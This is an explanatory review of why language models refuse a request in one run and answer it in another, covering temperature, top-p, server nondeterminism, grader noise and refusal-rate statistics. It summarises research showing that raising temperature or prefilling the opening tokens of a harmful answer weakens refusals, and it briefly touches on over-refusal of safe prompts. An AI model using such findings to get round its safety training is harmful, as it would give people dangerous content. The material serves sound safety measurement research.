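# Sampling randomness and inference nondeterminism as causes of varying refusals in language models

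## How a language model comes to refuse, and what can differ between two runs

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it is given. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Safety researchers measure this behaviour by sending a model a set of test prompts and counting the refusals, often using only one response per prompt. The count depends partly on chance, because a model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in another.

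In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to pick the one advertising agency now in business that, in its opinion, is the most complacent about problems it has long known about. This is a borderline request because the answer would do little harm but would accuse a real company on thin evidence. Jordan sent the question four times, each time in a new conversation, and three of the four replies were refusals. A tester who sent the question only once could have recorded either outcome.

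An *item* is a test prompt plus everything else the model reads before it starts writing. A *sample* is one complete response, and a *run* is one pass over a set of items, with one sample per item unless the tester states otherwise. A *flip* is a change in an item's label between samples or between runs. Explaining the flip in Jordan's example requires following a response from the prompt to the label and looking for steps that can come out differently the second time.

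### From prompt to text

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the process for readers without a technical background. Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at each step it computes one number for every token in that vocabulary. This number, the *logit*, is a raw score for that token as the next piece of text, given everything so far. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the *softmax* function converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

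p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability and K is the size of the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. (A system can also divide the logits by a setting, the temperature, before this step, which makes the probabilities more even or less even. The toy figures use a temperature of 1.)

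Any randomness enters when the system picks one token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the highest-scoring token, so in the toy case it takes the first one every time. This is what a temperature of zero means in practice. *Random sampling* gives each token a chance equal to its probability. It works as if the four probabilities were laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and the computer drew a random number in that range. A draw of 0.5 picks the first token, whose stretch runs from 0 to 0.637, and a draw of 0.9 picks the third.

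Many systems exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. *Top-p* sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, the toy example keeps three tokens, so the fourth cannot be drawn at that step, however many times a tester samples.

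The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting number, the *seed*. If two copies of a model start from the same text, compute the same probabilities and use the same seed, they will pick the same first token. Both copies then have the same text and generator state, so they pick the same second token, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal use this argument to show that a random process can be repeatable. It holds only while both copies compute equal logits for equal text, which a commercial service may not guarantee.

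After each pick, the new token joins the text and the model computes logits for the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-response token or the response reaches a length limit. Since every token becomes input for the later ones, one different pick can make two responses differ from that point on. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, so regularly that Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, look for them by comparing the start of a response with a list of known openings. Two responses can therefore differ within the first sentence, when one begins such a phrase and the other begins an answer.

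### What counts as a refusal

Language models refuse mostly because they are trained to. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) notes that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such training from defences outside the model, mainly input and output filters. Jordan finds three layers on commercial services: a classifier that stops the request before or while the model writes, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. A benchmark can count all three in one refusal rate. Jordan logged the blocks separately because only the written refusal is generated token by token.

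A *grader* then labels the text. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another language model. A program can search for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which is how *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) detects refusals. People and language models can apply a finer scheme, commonly with the labels *refused*, *partly answered* and *answered*.

Röttger and colleagues used these three categories to study prompts that are safe but look unsafe. They count a response as a full refusal if the model says it will not answer, even if it offers an alternative, such as decorating a piñata when the user wants to smash one. They count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, whether or not the answer is right. A partial refusal mixes the two. In one of their examples, the model calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there.

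Other researchers define the labels a little differently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) applies the three labels to harmful requests and reserves the middle one for limited information with caveats or warnings. Jordan's rubric classifies replies by the content that reached the user, so a partial answer withholds the core of the request or hedges until little substance remains. It also has a fourth label for replies that only ask a clarifying question. The same reply can get different labels under these schemes. If it opens with a refusal and then supplies everything the user wanted, Röttger and colleagues would call it partial, while Jordan's rubric seems to make it a full answer.

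Tests with only two labels must assign partial answers to one or the other, and Larsen computes the results both ways. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other response gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, so a willing but useless reply can score as low as a refusal. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, researchers must also decide what the grader should read. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the grader reads only the prompt and the final response.

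The labeling scheme affects what counts as a flip. For example, a change from refused to partly answered counts as a flip with three labels but may not with two.

### The prompt sets

Many of the prompts used in this field come from three public collections. AdvBench, the oldest, has 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote. Souly and colleagues criticise it as repetitive because 24 of the requests ask how to make a bomb.

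HarmBench has 510 items, which Mazeika and colleagues designed to violate laws or widely held norms. Of these, 200 are direct requests, 100 come with a passage of background that the request refers to, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 include an image. Tests of text-only models use the first 400. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) breaks down 398 of those by subject:

| Subject | Items |
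|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 67 |
| Misinformation | 65 |
| Illegal activities | 63 |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 |
| Harassment | 25 |
| General harm | 22 |

The copyright items differ from the others in that reciting a song lyric is much less obviously harmful than explaining how to make a poison. A model's training may also have left the boundary between answering and refusing less clear for these items.

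StrongREJECT, a collection built by Souly and colleagues, has 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. About a tenth of the prompts come from AdvBench. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from the major providers refused and whose answers consisted of facts a reader could check. This selection matters for studying chance, because a set of requests that models already refused probably contains few borderline ones like the advertising question, at least for the models of that time.

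Larsen pooled AdvBench with the text part of HarmBench, removed duplicates and near-duplicates, and kept 876 items, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each item is the plain request, without the strings of text that attackers add to get around a model's training.

### Three places where two runs can part

If the label changes while the item, the model and the settings stay the same, the cause can be the random draw, the arithmetic on the server, or the grader.

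The random draw is the obvious possible cause of the variation in Jordan's example. Jordan specified no temperature, top-p or seed, so the replies came from Anthropic's default sampling, as they would for an ordinary user. Larsen deliberately varied the draw, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for 20 samples per item from each model.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but on a real server the same prompt may still get different responses. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero "to make responses deterministic", and Mazeika and colleagues likewise assumed that greedy decoding gives one fixed response per prompt. However, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines,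 the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. (A server free of this effect is called batch-invariant.) The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens and so change which one greedy decoding picks. Random sampling with a fixed seed can vary too, because the differences move the borders between tokens' stretches, and a draw close to a border can then fall on the other side. *Inference nondeterminism* means the differences in output that remain when the prompt, model, decoding settings and seed all stay the same.

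The grader alone can cause a flip by giving the same text two different labels. To compare models, Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were also sampled randomly. Larsen found cases in which it labelled identical responses differently. Researchers try to limit such errors by using several graders. Jordan had two models grade every reply, both from companies other than the tested model's developer. Howard and colleagues took the majority label from three graders, and Röttger and colleagues collected two annotations for each prompt and discussed disagreements.

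In the advertising example, all three sources could have contributed to the variation, and four labels are not enough to separate them. A researcher also needs the responses. If identical responses received different labels, the likely cause is the grader. If the responses differ at temperature zero with everything else held fixed, the arithmetic caused that difference, though a grading error may still explain the change of label.

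### Changed prompts and changed models

A different prompt can also change whether a model refuses, but that change is not random. Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and the model refused fewer safe prompts without it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* varies the persona in the prompt and the wording of the task. Jordan's main experiment changes the earlier part of the conversation but keeps the final question the same word for word. In each case the model receives different text, so each version is a different item. Hydari and Iqbal add a less visible case, in which a system that looks up documents or web pages before it answers may give the model new material each time, even though the user has typed the same thing.

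The model itself can also change between runs, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and users may not notice. Of the nine models in Jordan's study, only GPT-5 mini was a pinned version, meaning a dated snapshot that a later tester can request again. Anyone repeating the experiment on the other eight would be testing whatever versions the companies were running by then.

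Sampling the same item repeatedly, with the same model and setup, averages out random variation and gives a more precise estimate of how often the model refuses. It does not correct for a change in wording or an update between two runs.

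## The refusal probability of a single item

Three of the four replies Jordan received to the advertising question were refusals. If Jordan had kept sending the question under the same conditions, the share of refusals would have settled near some fixed value, called the item's *refusal probability*, p. Four replies give only a rough estimate of p.

### Adding up the responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the text before it. The refusal probability is the total probability of all the responses that count as refusals:

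p = Σ P(x | c) · r(x)

Here c is the item, the sum runs over every possible response x, and r(x) is 1 if x counts as a refusal and 0 otherwise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a harmful answer to a single query in the same way, with a judge of harm in place of r.

Suppose a model starts its response with "I" 70% of the time and with "Sure" 30% of the time. It refuses in 90% of the responses that start with "I" and in 5% of those that start with "Sure". Its refusal probability is then p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645.

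The probabilities P(x | c) depend on the model version, the decoding setting and the serving setup, so p is defined only when a tester has specified all three. Lowering the temperature, for instance, can change p itself as well as reduce the noise around it. Wang (2025) makes this point about test scores in general in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and notes that averaging over many samples, by contrast, does not change the expected score. The seed has to vary between samples because a fixed seed would mostly return the same response.

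A tester also needs a rule for partial answers. Larsen found that, on average across four models, 24.9% of items flipped when "refused", "partly answered" and "answered" were separate labels. The figure fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as answers and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

With the rule in place, each independent sample is a yes-or-no draw. Score a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0, and the average score is p. A refusal lies 1 − p above that average and occurs with probability p. Any other response lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore

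p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

### Numbers that resemble p

Estimating p takes many full responses, so researchers often use a measure that takes less compute, based on the start of the response. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the first-position probabilities of the tokens most likely to begin a model's refusals. For Google's Gemma 2B IT, it used only one token. In the made-up example, using only "I" would give 0.7 instead of 0.645. The gap is small there because the responses that start with "I" but go on to answer are partly offset by those that start with "Sure" but later decline.

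*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of every phrase on a fixed list of longer openings, such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able". This "refusal response probability" covers only refusals that begin with one of those phrases. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses a similar sum and warns that it favours short phrases, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. If the list contains both a phrase and a longer version of it, the sum counts some responses twice.

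These shortcuts can be far from p. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would open its response with "I can't". The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts, but this probability was tiny even for prompts it refused. On one set, the cut-off that best separated refusals from other responses was a predicted probability below one in a trillion. Howard and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. Of the responses that their graders labelled as refusals, 75.8% began with a known refusal phrase at a temperature of 1.0, and 51.1% at 2.0. The others refused in different words, for example by calling the act illegal and unethical.

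*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains models to begin every refusal with a special marker. The marker makes a refusal very likely but does not guarantee one, so the study still uses a language model to grade the text.

Another shortcut is to ask the model whether it would refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict this for each request and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then sent the same request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.9% of the time. But the confidence ratings are not a reliable indicator of p. They should be low for items near p = 0.5, where any prediction is close to a guess, yet GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

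Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that the models refused only some of the time. This drop is easy to overinterpret because Gondil collected only about three responses per request from each model, one for the original wording and one for each of two paraphrases. A model with a mixed record on a request had therefore nearly always refused one or two of the three wordings, and if it made the same prediction for all three, it could be right at most two times in three. The small number of responses also undermines Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely close to evenly split. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but three responses cannot produce such a rate.

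Some researchers reduce repeated samples to a majority label, which discards most of the information about p. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sent questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to Llama-3.1-8B ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. They sorted the questions into three groups, with zero, one to five, and six to ten refusals. A question refused six times is in the same group as one refused ten times, although the estimates of p are 0.6 and 1. The group with no refusals also mixes questions with different values of p, since a question with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being placed in it.

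The refusal rate of a prompt set is an average of p over many items, and very different sets can have the same average. If a model always refuses half the items in one set and always answers the other half, its refusal rate is 50%, and repeated samples of the same item never disagree. If every item in another set has p = 0.5, the expected rate is also 50%, but two samples of the same item disagree half the time. Wang splits the total variance of test scores into variance from differences between questions, which is the only kind in the first set, and variance from different answers to the same question, which is the only kind in the second.

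### The Safety Stability Index

Larsen summarises an item's labels with the *Safety Stability Index*, the share of samples that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted content produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 when all the labels agree, and with three possible labels and 20 samples it cannot fall below 0.35. Larsen calls an item unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree, and describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. For Llama 3.1 8B, 10.4% of items fall below 0.8 and 17.6% fall below 0.9.

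With two labels, the index estimates the larger of p and 1 − p. An item that the model refuses 90% of the time therefore gets about the same index as one that it answers 90% of the time. The index also tends to be too high in small samples, because one label is usually ahead by chance. For an item with p = 0.5, the index averages 0.69 with five samples and 0.59 with 20.

A more serious problem is that Larsen pools the samples from all four temperatures in the main figures. Each temperature has its own p, so the pooled share of refusals estimates the average of four probabilities. No user faces that average, since each response is sampled at one temperature. In an extreme case, a model might always refuse an item at temperatures of 0 and 0.3 and always answer it at 0.7 and 1.0. The pooled index would then be 0.5, the same as for a coin toss, even though the index at each temperature would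 be 1.

Larsen acknowledges that tests at a fixed temperature may behave differently and reports the index separately for each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averages 0.985 at temperature zero and 0.926 at 1.0, compared with 0.944 for the pooled samples. The per-temperature values are somewhat inflated because they are based on only five samples per item.

### Flips and the number of samples

The chance of seeing a flip follows directly from p. In n independent samples with two labels, there is no flip only if every response is a refusal, which has probability pⁿ, or if none is, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flip is what remains:

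1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For two samples this equals 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of a single draw. With more samples it rises quickly:

| Refusal probability | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

An item with p = 0.9 will probably look stable to a tester who samples it twice and unstable to one who samples it 20 times, although the model behaves identically in both tests. Flip rates from different numbers of samples are therefore not directly comparable. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports that 23.6% of items flipped over five samples at a temperature of 1.0, and 27.3% over 20 samples pooled across temperatures. Taking more samples raises the second figure, while including lower temperatures reduces it.

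Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing label counts for each item. If k of an item's n samples are refusals, the chance that two of those samples, picked at random, have different labels is 2k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)]. For example, one refusal in five samples gives 0.4. Averaging this chance over all items estimates the two-sample flip rate, whatever n was.

The flip formula applies to one item at a time, and putting a set's average refusal rate into it can give a badly wrong answer. For example, Howard and colleagues took the 1,107 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled each one ten times at a temperature of 1.0. About 5.5% of the samples were not refusals. If every prompt had the same 5.5% chance, about 43% of the prompts would produce at least one non-refusal in ten samples. Only 17% did, and those prompts averaged about three non-refusals each.

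### Hard cases

A response may open with "I can't help with that" and then give full instructions. Whether it counts as a refusal depends on the labelling rule, but the grader has to read the whole response to apply that rule. A short limit on response length can therefore affect p by cutting off the part where the model helps. Howard and colleagues stopped responses at 128 tokens, Epifantsev and colleagues at 256 and Larsen at 512.

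The opposite pattern, in which a response starts as if to help and then declines, seems to be rare. Howard and colleagues found it in 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals from seven models. In 30 of the 31, the refusal began within the first 64 tokens, although they would have missed any that began after their 128-token limit.

Models that reason before answering sample both the reasoning and the final response, so chance can affect refusal at either stage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt and then five final responses from each piece. Holding the reasoning fixed removed much of the variation in whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, a model consistently complied when its reasoning began with trying to figure out how someone might do it, and consistently refused when its reasoning began with noting that someone was asking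 how to do it.

For a model that reasons before it answers, p is the average refusal probability over all the reasoning it might produce, weighted by how likely each piece is. If one of two equally likely lines of reasoning always ends in a refusal and the other always ends in an answer, then p = 0.5, even though the outcome is certain once the reasoning is finished. Responses that share the same reasoning are not independent draws, so for an item like this one, five responses from each of five pieces of reasoning give little more information about p than five independent responses would. A tester who wants to estimate p should generate new reasoning for every sample.

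If a tester counts a response blocked by an outside filter as a refusal, p describes the whole service, not just the model. Let m be the probability that the model itself refuses, and b the share of its other responses that the filter blocks. Then p = m + (1 − m)b. With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, p is 0.8, the same as for a model that refuses 80% of the time and has no filter. The tester can distinguish the two only by recording blocks separately, as Jordan did.

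Under greedy decoding in exact arithmetic, the model would always give the same response to an item, so p would be 1 if that response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. On a real server, the batch can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that such a server could be fully deterministic if the entire batch counts as its input. But a user controls only one prompt in the batch and cannot see the others.

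For that user, p can lie between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero. It is the share of the time that the server's conditions lead to a refusal. If a refusing and an answering first token are nearly tied, and the refusing one scores higher in 30% of batches, p may be around 0.3. p depends on traffic, so it could differ between a busy afternoon and a quiet night. Requests sent within the same minute may also meet similar conditions, and so reveal less about p than the same number spread over a day.

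## How temperature splits decisions between refusing and answering

At a temperature above zero, a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another, even if the server's arithmetic never varies, because the model's tokens are sampled at random. The temperature controls how often the model samples a token other than the most likely one.

### The temperature formula

The temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

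p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

At T = 1, the formula is the plain softmax function. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, and a higher one narrows them. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy vocabulary of four tokens, the top token has a probability of 0.64 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, but the top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Software therefore treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

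Suppose that a response has only two possible openings, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer, and that the logit of the refusing one is higher by a lead of g. The probability of the answering one is then

1 / [1 + exp(g / T)]

With a lead of 2 and a temperature of 1.0, exp(2) is about 7.39, so the probability is 1/8.39, or 11.9%. The table gives the chance of drawing the answering opening for a near tie, a moderate lead and a large one:

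| Temperature | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.9% | 0.13% | under 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 42.9% | 5.4% | 0.02% |
| 1.0 | 45.0% | 11.9% | 0.25% |
| 1.5 | 46.7% | 20.9% | 1.8% |

At all four temperatures, a near tie gives refusing and answering close to even odds, and a lead of 6 for refusing makes an answer rare. But with a lead of 2, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 makes the answering opening about 90 times as likely. Ordinary settings fall within this range. Ollama, a program for running open models, uses a temperature of 0.8 by default, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). At that setting, a lead of 2 leaves the answering opening with a 7.6% chance.

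The same percentages apply when the answering opening leads. If it leads by 2 logits, the model draws the refusing opening 11.9% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. A higher temperature therefore adds answers to items that the model usually refuses, and refusals to items that it usually answers. With only two possible openings, the refusal probability moves towards 0.5. With a real vocabulary it may move towards a different value, because thousands of other tokens also gain probability, and the value depends on how many of them lead to a refusal.

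Top-p sampling can reduce the smaller probabilities to zero. Suppose p is 0.9 and the software applies this cut-off after the temperature. With a lead of 2 and a temperature of 0.7, the refusing opening has a probability of 94.6%. This exceeds 90% on its own, so the answering opening's probability drops from 5.4% to zero. At a temperature of 1.0, the refusing opening has a probability of only 88.1%, so both openings stay in and the chance of an answer remains 11.9%. Two testers who use the same temperature but different cut-offs can therefore get different refusal probabilities for the same item.

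### Why the first few tokens often settle the response

The formula covers a single pick, and a response can run to hundreds of tokens, but one pick can still decide whether the model refuses because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with the base models, which have had no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position in the answer. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

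Two further experiments show that a response's opening strongly affects whether the model refuses. When Qi and colleagues forced the base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. In the second experiment, they started the chat models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more of these tokens, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

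They also suggest why training has this shallow effect. People rarely write training examples in which a response starts to help and then refuses. Later in training, the model learns from scores on its own responses. Those responses nearly always open with a refusal when the request is harmful, so the scores seldom penalise what the model would write after a different opening. This would explain research from 2023 in which changing the decoding settings weakened open models' refusals, since a random draw only had to produce a different opening.

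However, a response can refuse without using the usual phrase. In the Qwen2.5-7B samples described earlier, Howard and colleagues found far fewer of the known refusal phrases at a temperature of 2.0 than at 1.0, yet coherent responses that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the samples without the usual wording still refused. The lead in the two-way formula should therefore be the combined lead of all refusing openings, which can be much larger than the lead of the most common one.

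The prompt seems to determine most of that lead. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal. For all seven models, the classifier scored a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time. Random sampling changes the outcome mostly for the minority of prompts where neither refusing nor answering is much more likely.

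A model can also start to help and then refuse. Howard and colleagues found 31 greedy refusals that began helpfully. In 29 of them, the model declined before supplying any of the requested content, typically right after offering to help. These reversals came early, a median of 22 tokens into the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a possible reason why later reversals are rare. As a harmful response grew longer, the model's internal state distinguished harmful content more clearly. But this signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, and it was weak at the response's ordinary tokens.

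Newer training methods can make the opening of a response less decisive. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with a standard method that teaches a model to prefer better responses to worse ones. Averaged across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe responses. A model trained this way should recover more often from an unlucky first token. However, the researchers supplied the responses, so the comparison does not give a flip rate at any temperature.

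### Models that reason first

A model that reasons before it answers randomly picks hundreds of tokens before its visible response begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* measured how much those picks contribute to variation in refusals, at a temperature of 0.6. It scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, and calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. For a version of Llama 8B that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation averaged 0.212 when the reasoning varied and 0.108 when it was fixed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the reasoning reduced the average from 0.045 to 0.003, so hardly any of the variation arose after the model had finished reasoning.

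The researchers then looked for where in the reasoning the outcome became fixed. They chose 32 prompts per model for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, cut the reasoning after each sentence, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In the Llama model, the first sentence often fixed the outcome, as it did for the identity-theft request. The two opening sentences in that example differ from their third word on, so a single random draw could determine which one the model wrote. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation decreased gradually over the whole reasoning. OpenAI trained that model to reason about its safety rules, whereas the Llama model only learned to imitate another model's text, but the two also differ in size, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

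The end of the reasoning can also affect whether a model refuses. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to read a refusal score from models' internal states as they reasoned. In models with weak safety training, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-trained models, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed little or no drop. The drop is not itself random, because those last tokens belong to a fixed template. But it would make a refusal's lead in probability over an answer smaller when the final response begins, giving random sampling more influence over which one the model produces.

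Temperature can affect even models trained to make the safety decision before they reason. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains such models. On WildJailbreak, a prompt collection that includes disguised harmful requests, they gave markedly more harmful answers once the temperature exceeded 0.8. Looser top-p and top-k limits (top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens) had a milder effect.

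### Flip rates at four temperatures

Larsen measured the effect of temperature on flips directly, in a study that first appeared in December 2025 and that Larsen revised in October 2026. With 20 samples for each of the 876 items, the four models gave 70,080 responses. They have 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The table shows the share of items with at least one flip under the three-label scheme, over the five samples at each temperature and over all 20:

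| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The flips at temperature zero cannot come from random sampling, and Larsen attributes them to server arithmetic and grading errors. The increase in flips above temperature zero fits the two-way formula. At a temperature of 0.3, an item with a lead of 0.2 already has an 87% chance of flipping within five samples. For an item with a lead of 2, the chance is 0.6% at 0.3, 24% at 0.7 and 47% at 1.0. Near ties would therefore produce most of the flips at low temperatures, and items with moderate leads would begin to flip more often as the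 temperature rises. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate hardly changes above 0.3, as expected if the model has many near ties and few moderate leads.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the items by keyword, and 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. The share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm, although there were only 15 self-harm items. The models fully answered 45.9% of the copyright requests, the highest rate of any category. Larsen suggests that the models have no clear line between harmful and harmless copyright requests. The labels may also be unclear, because a small model that cannot recall a song may invent lyrics, and a grader then has to decide whether that counts as an answer.

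The exact percentages may be unreliable. They imply 100 unstable copyright items and 26 unstable hacking items, but no model has more than 105 unstable items in total in Larsen's main comparison. Larsen seems to have calculated the category figures differently, perhaps using the study's other grader. The ranking is still believable because the gap between copyright and the other categories is so wide.

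### What two-way labels remove

Larsen's average flip rates under the three labelling rules (24.9%, 17.8% and 11.4%) also reveal what kinds of flips occurred. Merging partial answers with full ones removes only the flips of items that never got a refusal, which come to 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1% of all items. Merging partial answers with refusals removes only the flips of items that never got a full answer, or 24.9 − 11.4 = 13.5%. The remaining items got at least one refusal and at least one full answer:

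| Labels that the item received over 20 samples | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Only one label | 75.1% |
| Refused and partly answered | 13.5% |
| Partly answered and answered | 7.1% |
| Both refused and answered, with or without partial answers | 4.3% |

On average, about one item in four flipped, but only about one in 23 ever went from a refusal to a full answer. The first figure is the right one for a tester who uses three labels and wants to know how far to trust a single label. The second is closer to what most people would picture when they read that a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Neither two-way rule isolates the items counted in the second figure, because each rule also counts some changes to or from a partial answer.

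### Does a higher temperature mean fewer refusals?

The formula predicts that raising the temperature weakens refusals, as researchers often say it does, but only for items that the model refuses under greedy decoding. Since models refuse most harmful prompts, they should on balance refuse such prompts less often as the temperature rises. But Larsen found the lowest rate of full answers, 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, 1.0.

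Larsen suggests that incoherence is the explanation. At a high temperature the model sometimes picks an unlikely token, and since every later token depends on it, the text can stop making sense. Such a response gives the user nothing harmful, so a grader may not label it as an answer. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of the responses as incoherent at a temperature of 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0. Larsen went no higher than 1.0, but turned off top-p and top-k, which left every token in the vocabulary available, and allowed responses of up to 512 tokens. Some incoherence is plausible under those conditions, but Larsen did not count incoherent responses.

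The drop could also occur with coherent text. For example, under greedy decoding a model might answer 5 of 100 harmful items, each with a lead of 2 logits, and refuse the other 95, each with a lead of 6. At a temperature of 1.0, the 5 items lose about 0.6 answers in total and the 95 gain only about 0.2, so the expected number of answers falls to 4.6. It then rises to 5.7 at 1.5 and 8.2 at 2.0, as the gains from the 95 items outgrow the losses from the 5. Items that the model usually answers, such as many of the copyright requests, could have this effect in Larsen's data. A third possibility is that some full answers became partial ones, which Larsen's rate of full answers excludes.

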